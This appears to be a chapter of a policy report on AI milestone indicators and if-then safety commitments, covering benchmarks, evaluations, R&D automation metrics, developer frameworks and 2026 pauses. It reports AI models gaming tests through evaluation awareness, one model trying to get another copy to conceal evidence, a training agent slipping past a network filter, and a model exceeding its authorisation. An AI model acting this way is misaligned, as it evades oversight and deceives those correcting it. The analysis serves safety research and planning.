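Single benchmarks stop being useful sooner. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Between the 5% and 97.6% results, Epoch had replaced the original 50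 problems with a corrected set of 43. A trigger written in 2025 would by then have referred to a superseded test, and an annual review could have missed most of the rise in scores.

Even when a test still works, the score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's memory and tools. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, on its launch day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. A trigger set at 80% would have fired only with the first harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models over time, but a plan should use the strongest harness available to judge what a developer or a thief could do with the model.

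Newer benchmarks are further from saturation. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed around valuable work in 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scores only 12%. Each task has a time limit of eight hours, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The best score on FrontierMath was even lower 14 months before that benchmark saturated, so a low score today is weak evidence that scores will still be low next year. The GDPx tasks also come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, which could make it easier for developers to train models for similar work.

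thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has finished pretraining but has had no further tuning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A developer can measure perplexity before turning the model into an agent that could cheat. But nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to a capability such as running a laboratory, so the measure is better for tracking the pace of progress than for marking a milestone.

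### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific and harmful, such as break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests directly affect decisions because safety frameworks tie safeguards to the results. In September, for example, OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its framework.

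Outsiders get little time to repeat such tests. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine how the model might affect AI research. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. A plan that requires an independent evaluator to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold must give the evaluator more access than this and the right to publish its finding.

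A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. On GDPx, safety filters blocked some of the work in three fields, and without those fields Astra moves from third place to first, as Tamindir notes. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version without filters. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a harder problem because the model may then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that no ordinary test before release could establish whether a model had merely learned to evade monitoring. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A plan can therefore use a high score to trigger an action, but it should not treat a low score as proof of safety if the evaluator lacked such access.

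### AI R&D automation

Measures of AI R&D automation are the most directly relevant to how fast later milestones will arrive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models, including those being measured, to rate who had led each piece of it.

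OpenAI instead uses a named milestone, the "automated research intern", a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached this milestone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Whether a system qualifies as an intern therefore depends on how much human help the definition allows.

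By October, OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day earlier in the year. More agent hours do not necessarily mean more scientific progress, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's computing power grew at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the agents' effect. The success rates are more informative, but they vary from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If researchers start giving agents harder work, the success rate understates progress. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could also lower the rate by deliberately assigning harder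 tasks.

Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind that conclusion provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. The Indian Express notes that by October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model were reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far above the doubling that METR estimated for the company's progress.

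Both figures could be roughly right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the unchanged half would take up nearly all the remaining time. A plan should base its trigger on the speed of the whole process, since this determines how soon the next model arrives.

METR's estimate of the whole process is the best independent check so far, but Infobae reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate also relies on models that the public has not seen. Anthropic's published figure, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. An observer with only public data would have seen a smaller acceleration at a later date.

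Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for its lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. This difference is much smaller than the doubling at Anthropic, so a plan for the whole industry should not treat one company's pace as typical.

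Anthropic's redactions stop outsiders from settling the matter, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on company policy. An indicator that a developer can withdraw is a poor basis for a government's plan. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. This would make the supply of data more secure, but someone would still have to audit the data.

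### Revenue and real incidents

Economic measures are harder to fake than survey answers because companies have to account for their income. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. This shift would have raised the combined rate even if neither company had sped up.

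Revenue also rises too late to guide many decisions. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. An unreleased model brings in no revenue from customers while it speeds up research inside the company. Planners can use revenue to prepare for effects on jobs or taxes, but it is a poor trigger for securing a laboratory.

A real incident shows what an AI system can do without any need for a test, and people act on incidents. OpenAI's researchers put 77% more documented working weeks into safety and alignment in September than in January, and OpenAI reports that the growth picked up after its response to the Hugging Face break-in. The drawback is that the harm may already have happened. A plan can reduce this problem by counting near misses as milestones, such as an agent that tries to get around a restriction and fails.

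A fall in reported incidents is hard to interpret, however. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. But METR warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reports should therefore not be enough on its own to end a safeguard.

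### Why "AGI is reached" is a poor milestone

Many plans are about AGI. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues against treating its arrival as a single point, and grades AI by its performance and the range of its abilities. An "Emerging" system does somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale the chatbots of 2023 were already "Emerging AGI", although the authors thought the "Competent" level was closer to what most people had meant by "AGI".

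The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows why AGI is of little use as a milestone in a plan. At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model. Live Science reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, replied that mastering the benchmark did not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. If people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, they will recognise it too late to trigger a prepared response. Brockman also had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model.

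A model's abilities are also too uneven for one label. Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness but scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks. It would be dangerous to wait for AI to become good at law before securing a model that can already break into computers. The levels are more useful if planners apply them to one activity at a time. An evaluator can test whether a model is "expert at finding software flaws", and planners can link that result to a particular action. *Levels of AGI* also grades autonomy separately, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone. A plan should do the same, since a company can choose to give a capable model very little freedom.

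### Combining indicators

Because every indicator has weaknesses, a plan can use several and call for action when, for example, two out of three pass their thresholds. The table compares this rule with a looser and a stricter one, using invented figures. Before AI reaches the milestone, each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm at any review. Afterwards, each takes six months on average to pass its threshold, with the same chance of doing so in any month. False alarms and delays in one indicator are independent of those in the others.

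| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at one review | Average delay after the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 2 months |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 5 months |
| All three | 0.1% | 11 months |

The delays are the average waits for successive indicators to respond. With three indicators yet to respond, the first response takes 6/3 = 2 months on average. The second takes a further 6/2 = 3 months, and the third another 6. Requiring two indicators instead of one cuts false alarms to about a tenth but adds three months of delay. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by almost 70% in that time. It makes sense to start cheap actions on one indicator and keep the two-out-of-three rule for expensive ones, with its thresholds set low enough to make up for the delay.

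It is doubtful that these indicators err independently, because METR's time horizon, the ECI and most benchmarks all rely heavily on software or mathematics with checkable answers. If three such indicators always erred together, the chance of a false alarm would return to 10% under any rule. Planners get more protection by combining a test, a measure from inside the company and a record of what happens in real use.

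The milestone at which AI does most of a developer's research might have three conditions. An outside evaluator would have to find that progress is at least twice as fast as before, agents would have to complete over half of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and AI would have to lead over half of the research work. In the latest figures, progress is about twice as fast at Anthropic, agents complete 35% of such tasks at OpenAI, and AI leads 26% of the research work at Anthropic. Only the first condition is arguably met, and METR's range for it extends down to 1.3 times. A real plan would need all three figures from each company.

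The plan must also specify how to count an indicator that stops working, as the time horizon did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the owner counts it as not passed, both remaining indicators must be passed, and the average delay in the invented example rises from five months to nine. If the owner counts it as passed, only one of the others must be passed, so the average delay falls to three months, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 19%. For actions that are easy to reverse, it is usually better to count a broken indicator as passed, because capability tests tend to break when models become too capable for them to measure.

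## How a milestone triggers an action

Once planners have an indicator, they must choose the value at which the action starts. That value depends on how long the action takes, since the indicator keeps rising in the meantime, and on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a late response.

### Counting back from the deadline

Suppose a developer wants its training computers isolated by the time AI can do a month of skilled work, a time horizon of about 167 hours. The move takes 12 months. If an indicator doubles every d months, it doubles T/d times during an action that takes T months. To finish by the time the indicator reaches h*, the developer must start at:

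h* / 2^(T/d)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so the developer should start when the horizon reaches 167/8, or about 21 hours. The table gives the starting horizon for other doubling times and for an action that takes only a month.

| Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month action | Trigger for a one-month action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 51 hours | 151 hours |
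| 4 months | 21 hours | 140 hours |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 132 hours |

All three doubling times are plausible readings of METR's data. The shortest, 89 days, comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and covers the period since 2024. For the 12-month action, the highest trigger is five times the lowest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contains all three triggers, so nobody could be certain which of them that model had passed.

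If a job takes T months and the developer assumes the wrong doubling time, it has T × (true doubling time / assumed doubling time) months to finish. For a 12-month move, a developer that assumes seven months when the truth is four has about seven months and finishes five months late. If it assumes four months and the truth is seven, it has 21 months and finishes nine months early. Planners should assume a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range, because finishing late leaves a dangerous model on exposed computers, while finishing early wastes some money.

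The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the doubling time is constant, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development. The second is that the owner knows the indicator's value immediately. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date the review assessed. Adding a delay of that length to the 12 months would lower the trigger from 21 hours to about 11.

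Shortening the action may help more than improving the forecast. For the one-month action, the three triggers are within 20 hours of one another, so the doubling time hardly matters. A developer that has already designed the isolated computers, ordered the equipment and approved the budget can wait much longer before it starts the move.

### The cost of being wrong

A simple rule in meteorology is to act on an uncertain warning if the probability of harm is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. If heating an orchard costs $1,000 and would save $20,000 of fruit from frost, the grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. Allan Murphy analysed this rule in *The Value of Climatological, Categorical and Probabilistic Forecasts in the Cost-Loss Ratio Situation* (1977).

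Suppose that delaying a training run by six weeks would cost a developer $2 billion, and that thieves who stole the finished model would do $500 billion of damage. If the security work done in those six weeks would reduce the damage by 40%, the loss avoided, L, is $200 billion. The developer should delay once it thinks the chance of such a theft is above 1%.

Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial", in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, replies that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. It concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

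The loss is even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If researchers cannot estimate the cost of today's cybercrime to within a factor of ten, they will not agree on the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, if C is between $1 billion and $10 billion and L is between $50 billion and $1 trillion, the probability that justifies a delay could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

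Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will put L so high that almost any probability justifies a delay, while someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will count the patients who die waiting as part of C. They can also disagree about how much of the loss a delay would avert. If a less careful rival trains an equivalent model on schedule, one developer's delay averts very little of the loss, so even a high probability of disaster does not justify the delay.

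A developer also has the wrong incentives for this calculation, because it loses most from a delay while the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore set its trigger too high. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic processes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a case for settling the acceptable level of risk before anyone estimates how much risk a particular model would add. That would at least make it harder to choose a standard that the model already meets.

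### Separate triggers for reporting and stopping

Telling a regulator that a model is approaching a milestone costs little, so the cost-loss rule justifies it at a low probability. Stopping a training run costs far more. A plan should therefore give the two actions different triggers, with a buffer between them. Continuing the example with a four-month doubling time, the plan might have three:

| Trigger | Time horizon | Action |
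|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 hours | The developer informs the regulator and an outside evaluator, who has four months to check the finding |
| Start | 21 hours | The head of security begins moving training onto isolated computers |
| Stop | 84 hours | The developer stops training more capable models if the move is behind schedule |

The stop trigger is half of 167 hours because a single new model can double the time horizon.

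In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a similar arrangement in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, while one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release.

It is hard to say how wide a buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to support a precise one. Instead, it required a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a dangerous capability.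 The new requirement better reflects the limits of the science, but it leaves the width of the buffer to the developer's judgement.

An early trigger can also turn out to be too cautious. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests instead. By contrast, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause because AI has already met or nearly met the triggers it imagines people would have written in 2020, such as signs that an AI is deceiving its developers.

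Developers learn that some early fears were exaggerated, but they also profit from reaching that conclusion. A plan can account for both by letting the developer change a trigger only while the indicator is still well below it, and only if the developer publishes its reasons.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He uses the term "tripwire" for a capability that makes new safeguards necessary. In his main example, the tripwire is an AI model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model has crossed the tripwire if it would give this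 person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting this help. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice means pausing development as its models near the tripwire.

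Commitments tied to a milestone are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards at the same time, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than testing for it.

The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody could do this responsibly. Evaluators can use laboratory tasks with harmless materials instead, but such tasks are slow and expensive, so most tests only ask the model questions about chemistry or biology. A model that fails these easier tests is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes them might not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers start the safeguards when tests show that a model is close to the tripwire.

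OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks of this general kind when he wrote. OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or below. Anthropic linked each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Google DeepMind listed capabilities and safeguards but decided case by case which safeguards each capability required. By 2025, nine of 12 published policies contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development, according to a METR survey that Anterola and colleagues cite.

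Some legislatures have since made frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. Developers still write the frameworks themselves, and Anthropic uses a separate document to meet California's requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, who calls that document weaker than Anthropic's voluntary policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

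### Comparing developers' thresholds

A plan for the whole industry needs triggers that mean the same thing at every company. Anterola and colleagues found that the three leading developers differ in their cyber thresholds. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is likely to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. Companies also often rely on their own unpublished tests.

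Anterola and colleagues put cyber thresholds on one scale by estimating the expected harm from each type of attack. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. The researchers then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If restricting the model to trusted users cuts exposure to a fifth, it adds only $50 million.

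This would let a regulator compare a powerful model that has few users with a weaker one that anybody can download. But most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a threshold for biological weapons.

They consider a common threshold more practical for AI R&D automation. Evaluators would measure the pace of AI progress, establish a baseline and test whether a new model breaks the trend. The evaluators would still have to agree on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR used Anthropic's pace before October 2025 when it found that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

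### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the earliest commitments of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

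The idea is sound, since two developers that join forces no longer have to race each other. But it has serious gaps as part of a contingency plan. The Charter doesn't specify whose estimate of the probability counts, who decides whether the rival is safety-conscious, or who at OpenAI must act. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over computers.

Forecasts from 2026 disagree about how close the industry is to the trigger. Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance of AI better than top human experts before 2028 would put it close, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would put it far away. OpenAI could also say that no rival would get there "before we do", which is hard to disprove when the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

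The *November update* from the Not For Private Gain campaign lists the clause, along with the rest of the Charter, as surviving OpenAI's corporate restructuring. *Our principles*, a newer statement by Altman (2026), omits it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before proceeding further, but specifies no trigger. The original clause would be more useful if OpenAI named an outside panel to judge the probability, listed the rivals it would consider assisting, and committed to a first step, such as stopping training of new frontier models while the two companies negotiate.

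### Anthropic abandons its unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

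Anthropic reasons that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed increased competition and the lack of effective regulation.

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude such commitments from AI companies are worthless.

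Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause that only helps a careless rival prevents little harm. But the company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it changed the rule when the rule was becoming more likely to matter. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Under the policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

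The new policy still contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it still has that lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

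Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it was almost three months early in meeting one of them, which called for an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Such targets can push a company to do useful work, but they don't oblige it to stop if the work fails.

### The record in 2026

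OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a capability threshold leading to action. In August the company said it could not rule out Astra reaching the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

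Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI could not have released Astra unless safeguards reduced its risk by two levels, from "critical" to "medium". OpenAI itself would have judged whether they did. In 2026, the highest rating led to restricted access and a brief partial pause, and much depends on how well the restrictions work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with its cyber filters switched off, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

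OpenAI paused training after two incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks in August, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a judgement it left to itself.

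The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This was a bigger sacrifice than a two-week pause, and OpenAI made it before the public had used the model.

On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the second judgement on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. The two judgements are compatible, but an if-then commitment that applied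 only to individual models would not have been triggered. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had also admitted it was sometimes slow to notice when its progress accelerated.

For this threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy calls for security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, checks on the models' alignment and an outside review. It calls for a delay only under the conditional promises. Yet Anthropic delayed pretraining, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models. The threshold did not cause the pretraining delay, which Tech Trenches found in a stock-market filing dated 26 October, two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

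Developers are evidently willing to stop for weeks, and sometimes longer, without a binding rule. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thinks it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the claim that no company can slow down by itself without regulation, and the Mythos delay counts against that claim. But a planner who needs a developer to stop for a year has no precedent. For pauses of a few weeks, the owners should prepare to use the time well, since the developer may decide to resume before they have finished.

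### Competition and the proposed remedies

In a simple model, two rival developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does, while a developer that pauses alone gains nothing. Whether promises between them can help depends on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses.

Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and a developer that pauses alone gains nothing. If a developer gains 2 by racing alone, it prefers to pause as long as its rival does. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability q, it can expect 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should pause if q is above one half. If it gains 4 by racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. Promises to pause then achieve nothing unless a third party rewards pausing or punishes racing.

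Conditional commitments suit the first case. Karnofsky proposed an early form, an "escape clause" that releases a developer from its promise if a rival that hasn't made the same promise is close to building more capable models. The clause makes the promise easier to make, but also easier to abandon. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did so. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. A condition that named only the two or three closest competitors would be easier to meet. It might even be realistic, since The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown.

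Laws can change the payoffs as well as the expectations. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Amodei that would let regulators block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, which suggests it thinks the industry could wait much longer if rivals had to follow the same rule. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators also require safety frameworks, which would make the two countries' rules more comparable even without a treaty.

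Outside verification makes each developer more confident that its rivals have paused, and a law needs it too. Outsiders can currently check very little. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something in that schedule, because it disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Regulators could attach similar penalties to false safety reports.

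Developers can make their pauses easier to check without waiting for a law. Before a pause begins, a developer could give an outside evaluator its training schedule and its conditions for resuming. It could also let the evaluator inspect the records of its computing clusters. The evaluator could then confirm publicly that training had stopped and that the developer had met its conditions before restarting, without revealing anything about the model.

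## What to do at each stage, in the plans published so far

Since 2025, several researchers have published plans broader than a developer's own policy, and most of these plans also assign work to governments. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) for a hypothetical developer called Magma. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what to do at different levels of political will. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty to halt AI development. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

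| Plan | Who has to act | When | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | One responsible developer | Before and after AI speeds up AI software research threefold | Build and prepare, then hand research to AI, join a long pause or drop out of the lead |
| Greenblatt | Governments, a leading company or a small team inside one | Whenever the political will exists | Spend the time available, from a few months to ten years, on safety |
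| AI Futures Project | The American and Chinese governments | Before AI research is fully automated (2029 in the scenario) | Slow development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then all countries | As soon as leaders agree | Halt the training of more capable AI, possibly for decades |
| Negele and colleagues | The president of the European Commission | Now | Commission a report on preparing for AGI |

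The plans disagree most about when to stop building more capable models. Clymer would have Magma continue until AI is already speeding up research considerably. Scher and colleagues want everyone to stop before AI can automate that research at all. Clymer's advice makes sense only if other companies would reach that stage anyway.

### Clymer's plan for Magma

Clymer assumes that progress will be fast and that Magma cares only about reducing extreme risks, such as human extinction. The turning point comes when AI speeds up AI software research more than threefold. Until then, Magma should follow three rules:

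- Build more capable models aggressively.
- Spend most of its safety resources preparing for later, more dangerous models.
- Concentrate that preparation on raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and developing extreme security.

Staying at the frontier gives Magma the best models for safety research and more influence over governments and rivals. But every leading developer can see itself as the responsible one, and if three companies all try to stay at the frontier, they are racing one another.

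After the turning point, Magma could aim for one of three outcomes. The first, which Clymer calls human researcher obsolescence, is that AI takes over development and safety work, and Magma's technical staff can retire. The second is a long pause that the frontier developers coordinate among themselves. The third is "self-destruction", in which Magma deliberately lets others overtake it. This would make sense if Magma could no longer make its own models safe and a more careful developer were close behind.

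Real developers may be near the turning point without having made the preparations. METR's range for Anthropic went up to about threefold, though that covers all progress, not just AI's contribution to software. The AI Futures Project also doubted Anthropic's security.

Clymer's plan also needs a routine for handling a model that looks unsafe, and Anthropic's alignment researchers have proposed one. The developer audits a model several times during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, its researchers quickly look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change their plans and explain why alignment seems intractable.

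Repeated attempts make it more likely that a misaligned model will pass an audit. If an audit catches 90% of misaligned models and every attempt produces a misaligned one, the chance that one passes is 10% on the first attempt but 41% within five. A developer should therefore decide in advance how many failed audits will make it stop.

### Plans for different levels of political will

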